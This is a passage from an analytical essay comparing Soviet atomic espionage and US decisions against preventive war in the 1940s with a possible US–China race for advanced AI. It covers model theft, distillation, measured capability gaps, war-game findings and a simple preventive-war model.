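The same study concludes that moral aversion mattered most, because Americans did not see themselves as people who start wars. The political scientist George Quester reached a similar view in *Nuclear Monopoly*. Blackwell, in *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, sums up his thesis as the claim that a liberal democracy could not have started a war of mass destruction in cold blood.

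The fullest official case against starting a war came in April 1950 in the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a strategy paper by a team under Paul Nitze of the State Department. *NSC 68* compares war with three other courses of action: carrying on as before, isolation, and a rapid build-up of military and economic strength. It argues that an atomic attack would be a powerful blow but would probably not make the Kremlin give in, and that Soviet forces could still overrun most of Eurasia. It also objects to war on moral and political grounds. A surprise attack would be "repugnant to many Americans", and responsibility for it would be "morally corrosive". Still more people in western Europe would doubt that the war was just, and the United States would find it hard to build a stable international order afterwards. Even victory would bring it little closer to winning the contest of ideas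 with communism.

NSC 68 permits striking first only if a Soviet blow is "on its way or about to be delivered", so it allows preemption but forbids preventive war. It warns that on existing programmes the United States would be in serious danger by 1954 as its advantage declined, and it proposes rearming to push that date back. Rearming was an alternative to attacking, and the United States could afford it because it had by far the larger economy.

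The moral and military motives are hard to separate because both were reasons not to strike. Truman wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace", but Gentile warns that Truman was reading later ideas about deterrence back into the 1940s. NSC 68 is similarly limited as evidence because it dates from after the monopoly ended. The strongest sign that military weakness was not the only reason is that the government never tried an ultimatum. Threatening the Soviets over the Baruch Plan would have required much less than fighting a war, and Stalin privately took the American bomb very seriously. NSC 68 says outright that the United States was not prepared to use its atomic superiority for coercion. Still, a president with 13 bombs had good reason not to make a threat he might have to carry out.

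Few officials asked for a serious plan, probably out of moral restraint, and those who looked into a strike found little to recommend it because of the military estimates. The case does not show what a democracy would do if its leaders expected a strike to bring few losses and were certain it would work.

### What if Washington had known about the spies?

The Americans had some warning of Soviet espionage. In September 1945 Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected with papers that exposed Alan Nunn May, who had known little about bomb design. The worst losses came to light through Venona, the American project to decipher Soviet intelligence telegrams, which began in 1943. In December 1946 its codebreakers read part of a message that listed scientists working on the bomb, but they could not identify Klaus Fuchs until September 1949, after the Soviets had tested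 their copy of the bomb. Fuchs confessed the following January. Venona implicated Ted Hall soon afterwards, but he admitted nothing when the FBI questioned him in 1951. The government would not reveal its codebreaking in court, so it never prosecuted him, and the public learned about Venona only in 1995.

CIA analysts knew about the theft but misjudged its significance. They decided that the shortage of ore cancelled out whatever the Soviets had gained from espionage. Steury cites an agency report of July 1950, five months after the arrest of Fuchs, which still maintained that the Soviets had got no benefit from penetrating the Manhattan Project.

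Suppose the codebreakers had identified Fuchs in early 1947 and the analysts had also believed the calcium reports. The analysts would have had to bring their forecast forward, perhaps to 1949. Groves and Anderson could then have pointed to a date, and no one could have told them there was plenty of time. The discovery would surely have caused anger too. In these respects, the case for a strike would have been stronger.

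The theft would also have made a strike look somewhat less useful, because it shortened the delay that bombing could cause. The Soviets would have kept the implosion design after losing a production reactor, but they would still have needed years to replace the reactor and its extraction plant. The greater difficulty in 1947 was that the United States had 13 bombs and did not know where the reactor was being built.

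The events of 1949 and 1950 offer a rough test of whether learning about the spies earlier would have led to war. Within five months, Washington learned that the Soviets had the bomb and that a spy at Los Alamos had helped them. The United States still had a large advantage, with around 300 bombs in mid-1950 against the 10 to 20 that the National Security Council credited to the Soviets. Advocates of war became bolder, as the speeches of that summer show, but Truman dismissed the idea of attacking. He ordered work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950 and later approved a huge rearmament. The test is imperfect because by then no strike could have kept the Soviets from getting a first bomb, whereas a strike in 1947 might have. Even so, it suggests that knowing about the spies sooner would more likely have led to an earlier American build-up, and perhaps a harsher line over the Baruch Plan,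 than to war.

### Did a second nuclear power make the world safer?

Hall thought he had reduced the danger of war. In a 1997 statement, he recalled worrying in 1944 about what the United States might do with a nuclear monopoly if a depression followed the war. He suggested that without a Soviet bomb the Americans might have used atomic weapons against China in 1949 or the early 1950s, and said that if he had helped to prevent this, he accepted the charge of changing history. The physicist Niels Bohr had urged Roosevelt and Churchill in 1944 to tell the Soviets about the bomb before it was ready, to head off an arms race. But Bohr wanted governments to agree on controls, while Hall acted on his own and gave one side the means to build a weapon.

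The American record from 1945 to 1949 counts against Hall's fear. The United States had its monopoly for four years, through the Berlin blockade and the Communist victory in China, and did not strike. His argument holds only if the Americans would have become more dangerous as their arsenal grew, during the extra year or two of monopoly they would probably have had without the spies. That is possible, since Truman said in public in November 1950, when Chinese troops were driving the Americans back in Korea, that he was considering the bomb. He did not use it, partly because he feared a wider war with the Soviet Union. But he would have had much of that fear even without a Soviet bomb, because of the Soviet army in Europe and the alarm of his allies. No document records an American leader saying that he would have used the bomb if the Soviets had not had one.

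The opposite charge is that atomic espionage helped cause the Korean War. In April 1951 Judge Irving Kaufman sentenced Julius and Ethel Rosenberg to death for their part in the spy ring that had included Ethel's brother, David Greenglass. He told them that in his opinion they had already caused the Communist aggression in Korea. He was guessing, but Soviet archives have since provided some support for a milder version of the claim. Stalin had refused several times to let Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader, invade the South. When he agreed, in talks in Moscow in April 1950, a Soviet summary records him as saying that the Americans were less inclined to interfere, and that the Soviet bomb reinforced this mood. The dates also fit, because if spying saved the Soviets one to two years, without it they would not yet have tested a bomb when the North attacked in June 1950.

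But Stalin also gave other reasons, which were probably more important. The Communists had won in China and signed an alliance with him, and Mao could now send troops to help Kim. American forces had left South Korea in 1949. The Soviet leadership turned Kim down again on 24 September 1949, almost four weeks after the successful test, so the bomb alone had not changed Stalin's mind. Even in 1950 he insisted on Mao's consent and warned Kim not to expect Soviet soldiers, so he was still afraid of fighting the United States.

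The Korean claim has better evidence than Hall's because it rests on a record of what Stalin said when he made the decision. That record supports the claim that the bomb helped lead to his decision, but nothing stronger. Both claims could be true, since the Soviet bomb may have made Stalin a little more willing to approve the war and Truman a little less willing to use atomic weapons in it.

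## If a follower can steal the technology, does it still have a reason to attack?

In the race for the atomic bomb, the Soviet Union was the follower, and it stole an American design and built a copy instead of attacking the United States. One explanation is that theft can substitute for attack. A follower goes to war to avoid being at the mercy of a rival with a decisive technology. If its spies can steal that technology, it can avoid that danger with much less loss than in a war.

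The Soviet case is weak evidence for this because Stalin had little choice. His forces could not reach the United States, and the two countries were allies while the Americans were building their first bombs. Writers on AI have since developed the argument more fully, usually with China as the follower. China has capable spies and could also seriously damage American data centres.

### A dilemma for the leader

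*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against a crash US programme to build ASI before China does. For the sake of argument, it accepts what supporters of such a programme usually believe, that ASI would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and put their own survival first. It derives a dilemma from these beliefs. If China can spy on the American project successfully, it may keep pace, and the United States will have paid for its rival's research. If China cannot, it may use force to stop the project.

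The second half holds only if China knows about the project but cannot copy it. This is plausible. Katzke and Futerman think an outsider could detect a large ASI project from its energy use, supply chains and researchers' activities, and little of this would show how the system works. A leader that protects its technical secrets but cannot hide the project is therefore in danger, because its rival can see the threat and has no peaceful way to match it.

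China might risk attacking a nuclear power if it hoped to keep the war small. Katzke and Futerman suggest that it could use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons against data centres and chip factories, and bet that the United States would not respond with a full nuclear strike. They call such an attack preemptive, but it would be preventive.

Tighter security could also make an attack more tempting, because extreme measures would probably concentrate the project in a few places, which are easier to destroy in one strike. These measures would also be expensive and might put off the best researchers. Katzke and Futerman doubt that even they would prevent all leaks, since a foreign intelligence service can bribe or blackmail staff, and some staff will leak out of conviction, as happened in the Manhattan Project.

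They consider three ways the United States could build ASI without a serious risk of war, and find none reassuring. China might not realise how much ASI matters, but then the United States would have no reason to race. The United States might hide its progress, but they think this is unlikely to work. Or China might think its chances of winning the race were good enough that it didn't need to risk an attack, but this requires a race so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

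Their list leaves out a rival that expects to come second and is not too worried about it. They omit this case because they assume that ASI brings its advantage in a sudden leap, so that finishing second is little better than not finishing. They say that if the gains came gradually, other states could stay roughly level with projects of their own. The dilemma therefore depends on the assumption of a sudden leap, which they take from their opponents and do not defend.

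### Letting the rival go first

Karl Mueller describes an unworried rival of this kind in his chapter of Kreps and colleagues. China might choose to be a fast follower, letting its rival go first and quickly copying the result. Its leaders would be content to see the Americans reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most mental tasks, because they would expect China to make better use of it. They might also doubt that the US government could control an AGI built by a private company. Such a government might see an attack as counterproductive, and Mueller presumes that it would prioritize espionage instead.

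An attack could cut a follower off from the research it relies on. Bombing the leading laboratory would destroy the work the follower planned to copy, and even modest sabotage might lead the victim to hunt for spies and tighten security. A state that depends heavily on copying therefore has a good reason for restraint. That reason is weaker for a state with strong research of its own, which could keep advancing while the leader was stalled.

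Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* discusses MAIM (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction), a proposed form of deterrence in which states sabotage any rival's bid for sole control of superintelligence. It gives several reasons why China might not attack, including confidence that it can catch up. Delaney points out that the United States would need a large lead to become supreme, and reaching superintelligence a week before China would not be enough. The gap may never grow large if AI improves fairly slowly, or if China can keep stealing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) even after American AI has begun to speed up its own development. In either case, China would have no decisive American lead to prevent. But Delaney also notes that China has less computing power, so it might fall behind even with the same models.

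He roughly estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed ASI. If China did expect this, he thinks there is about a 60 percent chance that it would do enough damage to delay American AI by at least six months. The chance of both is therefore about 42 percent. But he thinks the damage would start with cyberattacks and that missile strikes are much less likely, so the chance of anything most people would call a war is considerably lower. He does not say how much of China's possible restraint would come from the hope of catching up and how much from fear of retaliation.

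A follower that expects to catch up also needs less reassurance. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They find that such a promise is hard to make credible if the United States is certain to gain overwhelming power, which is the commitment problem again. But a rival that thinks the American advantage will be temporary only has to trust the promise until that advantage ends. Theft can therefore make reassurance easier by shortening the time the leader has to keep its promise.

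### How reliable must the spies be?

The model of preventive war gives some idea of how well theft has to work to remove the follower's reason to attack. It compares the value of attacking now, (p1 - c)/(1 - d), with the most that the follower can get by waiting, 1 + d(p2 - c)/(1 - d).

As an illustration, suppose a follower has a discount factor d of 0.9, a cost of war c of 0.2 and an even chance of winning now (p1 = 0.5). If the leader finishes and the follower has copied nothing, the follower's chance of winning a later war, p2, falls to 0.2. Attacking now is worth (0.5 - 0.2)/0.1 = 3. A later war would be worth nothing to the follower, so waiting is worth at most 1, the value of everything in dispute today, and the follower attacks.

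If the follower is certain to steal the technology, and the theft holds p2 at 0.45, waiting is worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.25/0.1, or 3.25. Fighting is worth 3, so the follower stays at peace. But spies are never certain to succeed. If the theft works with probability q, waiting is worth 1 + 2.25q on average, which reaches 3 only when q is about 0.89. A follower with an 80% chance of stealing the technology would still attack. The required probability is so high because successful theft makes waiting only 0.25 better than fighting, while failed theft makes it 2 worse.

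The copy also has to be nearly as good as the original. Even if the spies are certain to succeed, waiting is the better choice only if the copy leaves the follower with a chance of winning a later war (p2) above about 0.42.

These results depend heavily on how much a war would cost:

| Cost of war (c) | Value of attacking | Value of waiting, no theft | Value of waiting, certain theft | Chance of theft needed for peace |
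|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 1.9 | 4.15 | 0.93 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 1 | 3.25 | 0.89 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 1 | 2.35 | 0.74 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 1.45 | none |

If the cost of war is 0.4 or more, the follower never gains by attacking, with or without theft. If the cost is low, theft removes the reason to attack only if it is almost certain. Espionage is most useful for keeping the peace at costs in between, which are high enough to make the follower hesitate but too low to deter it on their own.

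The calculation assumes that the follower has to decide whether to attack before it learns whether the theft has worked. If it will find out while it can still attack on the same terms, it does better to wait, whatever the odds of success. A follower that would otherwise always attack, and whose spies have a 70 percent chance of success, would then attack only if the theft failed, or 30 percent of the time. But those attacks would come late in the race, when the leader is nearly finished and the follower has no other way to catch up.

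### What the thief still has to manage

Theft can replace an attack only if it comes soon enough. If the copy in the example arrives one period after the leader has finished, and the follower gets nothing in that period, waiting is worth just over 3, barely more than attacking. If the copy arrives two periods late, waiting is worth 2.82 and the follower attacks. Even these figures overstate the value of waiting, because a leader with a decisive advantage might use the delay to shut down its rival's programme.

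How far a follower can safely lag depends on how fast the leader turns the technology into power. Mueller assumes that economies and armed forces would need more than a few years to absorb AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that a small technical lead may not be enough to dominate rivals. They imagine AI advancing through numbered levels of capability and suggest that a state might need to reach level 30 while its rivals were still at level 15. If so, a follower that relies on theft could stay a few levels behind and still be safe. But if AI went from level 15 to level 30 in a few months, that follower could fall too far behind even if it had stolen everything worth having at the start of the year.

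The follower must also be able to use what it steals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that theft keeps a leader from pulling away only if the thief has the skill to run and improve the model. A shortage of chips may delay a state that steals AI, as a shortage of plutonium delayed the Soviets, though how much of a lead such theft can erase is a separate question. A state that cannot use stolen technology may have more reason to attack than one that can. Delaney thinks Russia might be more willing than China to attack American AI projects because Russia cannot otherwise compete.

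One theft may not be enough, because the leader keeps improving its technology. If the follower in the example needed three successful thefts in a row, each attempt would need a success chance of about 96 percent. Penetration, meaning lasting access to a rival's programme through people or computer systems, makes repeated theft easier. But the leader can end that access by arresting one person or repairing one piece of software. A follower that neglected its own research because it had a good source will be in serious trouble if it loses that source just as the leader speeds up.

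The leader's security measures could create this situation. They might also raise the value of an attack, if Katzke and Futerman are right that a well-guarded project would be more concentrated. In the example, if concentration raised the follower's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.55, attacking would be worth 3.5, and the follower would attack even if theft were certain to succeed.

The decision to attack also depends on whether leaders trust their spies. Leaders act on their own estimate of the spies' chance of success, which may be far from the true chance. Beria, for example, never fully trusted the stolen atomic papers. An intelligence chief can show a ruler what his agents have already stolen, but he can't prove that they will get the next secret. A stolen AI model would be harder still to trust, since its makers could have tampered with a copy they expected someone to take. Leaders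 may also trust their spies too much. That favours peace for a while, because a government that wrongly thinks it is about to catch up has no reason to attack until it discovers its mistake.

### What players did in war games

No government is known to have faced this choice over advanced AI, so the nearest thing to evidence comes from games. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, describe 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing exercise that three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Most sessions had 8 to 12 players, in teams representing the American and Chinese governments and large technology companies. Each turn stood for two years. Teams chose their actions without knowing what the others were about to do, and could keep some actions secret.

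Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events in all the games, and it could succeed late in a game even when companies and governments had pooled their defences. Yet in "quite a few games" the side that was behind also attacked to stop the leader from finishing. Some of the late-game conflicts were fought with computers and some with troops, and in a few games players used nuclear weapons.

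Followers that had every opportunity to steal also attacked. This may count against the idea that theft replaces attack, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not report how often the attackers had tried to steal the technology and failed, which is when Katzke and Futerman would expect an attack. In the example of an attack that Gruetzemacher and colleagues give, China and the Chinese company Tencent learn that Alphabet, Google's parent company, is pursuing the most advanced AI in the game, and they launch a cyber operation to halt the work or to put themselves in a position to take the technology. The same break-in can serve for both theft and sabotage, so a follower does not always have to choose between them.

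Successful theft did not reliably calm the players either. When one side stole the leader's secrets on the final turn, the players sometimes escalated rapidly and sometimes negotiated. In other games neither side reacted, and both rolled dice to see whether their AI was safe. The facilitators came to see such thefts as one of the most likely triggers of a conventional or nuclear war late in a race. This could mean that theft alarms leaders more than it reassures followers, but it is impossible to tell without a breakdown of who attacked whom.

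The games are better evidence of what players may think of doing than of how likely governments are to do it. The facilitators designed the game and judged the results of the players' moves. They later drew their conclusions partly from memory, and only 17 of the 43 games had standard written records. The game also reached its decisive point when a team deployed the most advanced AI, so players could not plan to let a rival win and copy the result a few years later. Players could also start a war without risking any real destruction. Katzke and Futerman cite the games as a sign that runners-up would attack, but the games are not strong enough evidence for that claim.

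### Preparing to do both

Most of these writers cast China as the follower. Jacob Stokes also considers the opposite case in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He advises the American government to prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China gets it first, and to run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. He has said publicly that intervention could include military strikes on Chinese data centres.

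Stokes divides the race into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is close to it, one alone has it, and both have it. The United States would have to intervene before China developed AGI, but the theft he describes would come afterwards. Washington would therefore have to decide whether to attack without knowing whether its spies would succeed. Under that condition, theft in the example above needs an 89 percent chance of success to prevent an attack. But preparing to steal the technology could reduce the pressure to attack, because a president with a believable plan for catching up has less reason to treat the last months before a Chinese breakthrough as a final chance.

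There may not be a clear final chance to attack. A state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, and Stokes thinks this might sometimes be unworkable. He also thinks the phases may blur together if AGI arrives gradually or if outsiders cannot observe its arrival. This would give spies more time but leave a government unsure whether it had already waited too long.

CNAS also urges Washington to keep American resources and technology from helping China's AI development. Each recommendation makes sense for a country that wants to stay ahead or catch up, but Beijing could draw up the same list. If both governments protect their secrets well, neither can easily steal the other's technology, and each loses its best alternative to force.

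### Would a nuclear-armed follower have anything to prevent?

If Fearon is right that AI could not reliably disarm a nuclear power, a nuclear-armed follower would probably be in little danger. In his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, he points out that the leader would have to find the follower's submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles and hit them all at about the same time. The operation would have thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could test it under real conditions. The leader could not be confident of success, however good its AI was.

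Fearon thinks a missile shield would not save the leader either. The follower could use decoys or missiles that change course unpredictably, or smuggle bombs into the leader's territory in advance. If it saw its deterrent weakening, it could also spread out its weapons and build more of them. Fearon admits that this kind of arms race brings dangers of its own, but it gives the follower another alternative to attacking, even without spies.

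Like successful theft, a secure arsenal keeps the follower's chances in a later war for survival close to what they are now. In the example, p2 therefore stays near 0.45 and waiting is worth more than fighting. The leader's own arsenal also exposes an attacker to enormous losses, so c is probably well above 0.4 in a war between nuclear powers. If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed follower has little motive for a preventive war, and its losses in one would be too great anyway. It might still steal AI to help its economy or its conventional forces, but peace would not depend on the theft.

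The example also fits Mueller's reply that leaders act on what they expect of AGI rather than on its real capabilities. If Chinese leaders thought American AI was about to neutralize their deterrent, they would act as if p2 were 0.2, even if it was really 0.45. Mueller compares a China facing decisive defeat in the race with Japan in 1941, which started a disastrous war out of strategic desperation.

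Mueller is right that a government could want to attack because it overestimates what AI will do in five years, which is an easy mistake to make. But it is much less likely to misjudge what American nuclear missiles could do to its cities today. Mueller thinks nuclear weapons may do much to discourage large attacks on either country's AI industry, but that small or deniable attacks are harder to deter because they might not provoke a nuclear response. So if leaders overestimate AI, hacking and sabotage are more likely than open war, though Mueller warns that a small conflict can grow into a big one.

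What a follower believes about AGI also depends partly on what people in the leading country say about it. Mueller advises the United States not to oversell AGI's military potential, but he notes that AI companies have strong reasons to oversell it because they want to attract investment. As an example, Katzke and Futerman cite Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic and wrote in 2024 that a coalition of democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". A Chinese official who believes such statements will think far more is at stake than Fearon does, and will want to be very confident in his country's spies before advising his government to wait.

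## How much of a lead in AI can theft erase?

A stolen AI model can be out of date within months, so the atomic bomb is a poor guide to how much of the gap with American AI China could close by theft, and for how long. The Soviets had the implosion design by the end of 1945, and it was still worth copying in 1949. China also has less of a gap to close, since its developers are roughly half a year behind American ones. It is hard to tell how much theft has helped them stay that close.

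### How far behind are Chinese models?

Evaluators measure the gap by testing a new Chinese model, finding the first American model that did as well, and counting the time between the two releases. Epoch AI, a research institute, compares models on an index that combines many tests, and CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre, uses a similar method. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), covers only skill in attacking computer systems. Some of these comparisons concern open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

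| Evaluator | Models compared with the frontier | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models, average since 2023 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested April 2026 | about 8 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyberattacks only | 4 to 7 months |

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Its results against American models were mixed, though some people thought the gap had gone. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it beat the best American models in a ranking of front-end coding, which means writing the parts of a website that users see. It did much worse on the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a test of expert mathematics. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*, it scored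 about 39 percent on them, while some American models score close to 90.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also found a large gap in hacking. The British and American evaluators asked models to turn 41 known flaws in browser software into working attacks. The best American models gained full control in about 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi estimated that the model was at least four months behind overall and probably six, close to the earlier measurements.

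Newspapers often give the gap as a percentage instead. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) put it at 2.7 percent in April, Bloomberg Intelligence at 6 percent in June, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) at about 3 percent in October. These figures don't form a trend, because they don't come from a single series of tests. They also can't be converted into time, which is what matters to a government deciding whether it can safely wait.

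Estimates of an AI lead in months measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. The follower will need the same time to reach the leader's current level only if it improves as fast as the leader did. In early 2026, open-weight models were four months behind the frontier, or eight points on Epoch AI's index. The frontier has gained an average of 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that pace eight points would take about seven months. The leaders seem to have gained those points faster than usual, so a follower that cannot do the same would need more than four months to reach their current level.

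The evaluators also mostly compare models that the public can use. If an American company has a better model it hasn't released, the true gap is larger by however long the company has held it back.

### What could a thief take?

A follower that obtained the weights of the leader's current model could skip the research and the training run, and would have a working copy as soon as it got the software running. It could also remove the safeguards and train the model further for its own purposes. But it could learn little from the weights about how the leader chose its data or which experiments led to the result, so a follower with only the weights would still have to work out how to build the next model.

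Stolen algorithms and training methods stay useful longer than stolen weights, because a follower can apply a good method to every later model. But the follower has to pay for a training run before it gains anything. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that such a run might take three months, while the leader moves further ahead. The essay also argues that copied ideas probably couldn't make up the difference for a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power, partly because the leader can copy the follower's ideas too.

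Epoch AI was considering ideas that spread through publications, gossip and people changing jobs. Theft could supply a record of what the leader tried and abandoned, which would be more useful. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, and stolen results would let them skip some of those experiments. The Soviets benefited similarly from the warning that a gun-type plutonium bomb would fail.

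Much knowledge about AI spreads without theft. After Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months from limited public information. OpenAI's o1 was the first "reasoning" model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and several other developers had their own within months. When the leader releases a product, it reveals that the technology works, which is a large part of the secret, just as the bombing of Hiroshima revealed that an atomic bomb could be built.

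Stolen training data would probably save a follower more money than time. American developers pay specialists to write worked examples and practice problems. Beren (2026) points out in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* that China has plenty of experts who could do the same work, and suspects that Chinese developers prefer to collect answers from American models because doing so is much cheaper and less trouble than managing people.

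Stolen chip designs take the longest to become useful. A follower with the plans for a better AI chip still has to manufacture it, and China is behind in making such chips. Some of the know-how is tacit, as it was at Oak Ridge. But if a follower overcame this, it would gain more than it would from stealing any single model, because it would have more computing power for everything it did afterwards.

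### Copying a model by asking it questions

A follower can also copy a model without infiltrating the company that made it. It asks the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This method is called distillation, and developers routinely use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models.

Training one model on another's answers, called distillation, works well within limits. DeepSeek's R1 model scored 71.5 percent on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. A smaller model with 32 billion weights, trained on R1's answers, scored 62.1 percent, but one with 1.5 billion weights scored only 33.8 percent. Distillation also doesn't require an enormous number of answers. According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) are enough to distill R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's model Claude.

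Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation lets a developer get close to the frontier with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less. If the saving were fourfold, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would compete as if it had two-fifths. Epoch AI admits that the evidence for its guess is thin, and distilled models may do better on standard tests than in ordinary use.

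Beren, whose company Zyphra distills other developers' models, thinks the benefit of distillation is easy to overrate. Developers mostly use another model's answers to give their own a start. The big improvements come afterwards from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems whose solutions a computer can check and learns from its successes. A follower has to do the reinforcement learning itself, with its own chips. This is compatible with Epoch AI's estimate, since a good start can save a lot of computing power and still leave the most important work to do.

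Distillation is also limited to what the original model will output. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weakness in hacking. This is plausible because the public versions of American models have safeguards against hacking requests, so their answers contain little attack code to learn from. If the leader stops selling access to its best model, rivals can no longer distill it. A thief who has the weights faces neither limit.

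### How long does a stolen model stay useful?

Suppose a follower is steadily seven months behind and steals the leader's best model. The theft closes the whole gap on the first day, but the leader keeps improving and the follower's own research continues. After seven months, the follower would have had a model as good as the stolen one without the theft. Its advantage over where it would otherwise have been therefore starts at seven months and shrinks to zero, averaging three and a half months. If its engineers need two months to get the stolen model working, the follower is only five months ahead of where it would have been when they finish, and that advantage disappears over the next five months.

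The follower gains more if it steals a model that the leader has not released. If that model is three months ahead of anything on sale, the theft initially moves the follower forward by ten months instead of seven. The follower also gains more if it can build its own models on the stolen one, since part of the benefit then carries over into later models.

A follower that steals repeatedly can stay close to the leader but would never be ahead. If it stole a new model every three months, its best model would be a month and a half old on average, and it would have to keep its access to the leader's systems hidden for years. A follower that relies on distillation also stays behind and has to keep copying new models, though on a smaller scale. According to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* (2026), Anthropic found that MiniMax switched nearly half of its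 traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its launch.

Open-weight models reduce the value of theft further. A state with hardly any AI industry can already download a model four to eight months behind the frontier, so stealing a released American model would gain it only those months. Theft would gain it more in fields where open-weight models are unusually weak. Cyberattack was such a field in mid-2026, and a government at odds with the United States would care about it.

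### Does the thief have enough chips?

Each running copy of a model needs its own share of computing power. With the same weights and a fifth of the computing power, a follower can run a fifth as many copies as the leader, or the same number at a fifth of the speed. If the leader has the equivalent of 500,000 tireless engineers, the follower has 100,000. In practice it has fewer, because it also needs chips to train its next model. The gap between real companies can be more than fivefold. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI together.

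How much this matters depends on the job. A country that wants AI to run its factories, offices and laboratories will get roughly a fifth as much work done, but a single hacking operation needs very little computing power. In UK AISI's tests, one long attempt by an American model to break into a simulated company network cost around $85. The same job would take a human expert about 20 hours. A follower with stolen weights could afford thousands of such attempts. Theft would therefore close the gap in cyberattack capability sooner than the gap in economic output, and a government worried about being disarmed or blackmailed may care more about the cyberattack gap.

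The shortage of chips was still slowing Chinese developers in late 2026. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. It expects to take 12 months or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Its newest model would then be at least six months old on average instead of three, even if each model was as good at release as before.

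Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and official documents for *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) and concluded that broader use of distillation could undercut American chip controls. Distillation reduces the computing power needed to train a model of a given quality. It does much less to increase the number of copies a country can run, although distilled models are often smaller and cheaper to use.

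### What changes when AI does the research?

In April 2026, Epoch AI thought that AI was speeding up research at the leading companies, perhaps noticeably but not decisively, and expected this to change within a few years. If it does, a stolen model will become outdated much faster, but it will also be more valuable because it can help build its successor.

Suppose AI lets the leader advance four times as fast as it used to, and a follower with a fifth of the leader's chips steals its best model on 1 January. The follower can run only a fifth as many AI researchers and experiments. But many researchers working side by side duplicate one another's efforts, so the follower may be less than five times slower. If speed rises with the square root of computing power, the follower advances at 45 percent of the leader's pace. By the end of the year, the leader has made four years' worth of progress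 at the old pace and the follower has made 1.8, so the follower has gone from level with the leader to 2.2 years' worth behind.

Without the theft, a follower that started seven months behind and kept to the ordinary pace would end the year about 3.6 years of ordinary progress behind. The theft has saved it 1.4 of those years, more than twice the seven months it could have saved when people did the research. Yet it is still much further behind than before it stole anything. To keep the gap within half a year of ordinary progress, it would have to steal a new model about every three months.

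An outside evaluator could easily miss this. The leader passed the follower's December level in mid-June, so the evaluator would report a gap of under seven months, about the same as the real gap today. But at its own pace, the follower would need almost 15 months to reach the leader's December level.

It is only a guess that research speed grows with the square root of computing power. If speed were proportional to computing power, the follower would end the year 3.2 years' worth of progress behind instead of 2.2. The leader might also run into problems that more AI researchers can't solve quickly, which would keep a stolen model current for longer. But if research does speed up in this way, computing power will determine who leads, and a follower that has relied on theft instead of attacking will have the least reason to keep waiting. The leader would also have a good reason to keep its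 best models for its own research, where nobody outside could distill them.

### What has anyone actually taken?

The clearest case of proven theft is that of Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer at Google who began copying confidential files to a personal account in May 2022. According to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026), the files included details of Google's own AI chips, the networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. Ding founded a company in China in 2023 while still working for Google. Prosecutors said he had told investors he could build a supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

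A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), the judge threw out the espionage counts in August because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government. The judge let the theft counts stand and sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. In October the US government imposed sanctions on Ding's company and on a Chinese investment firm and its funds. Ding is appealing.

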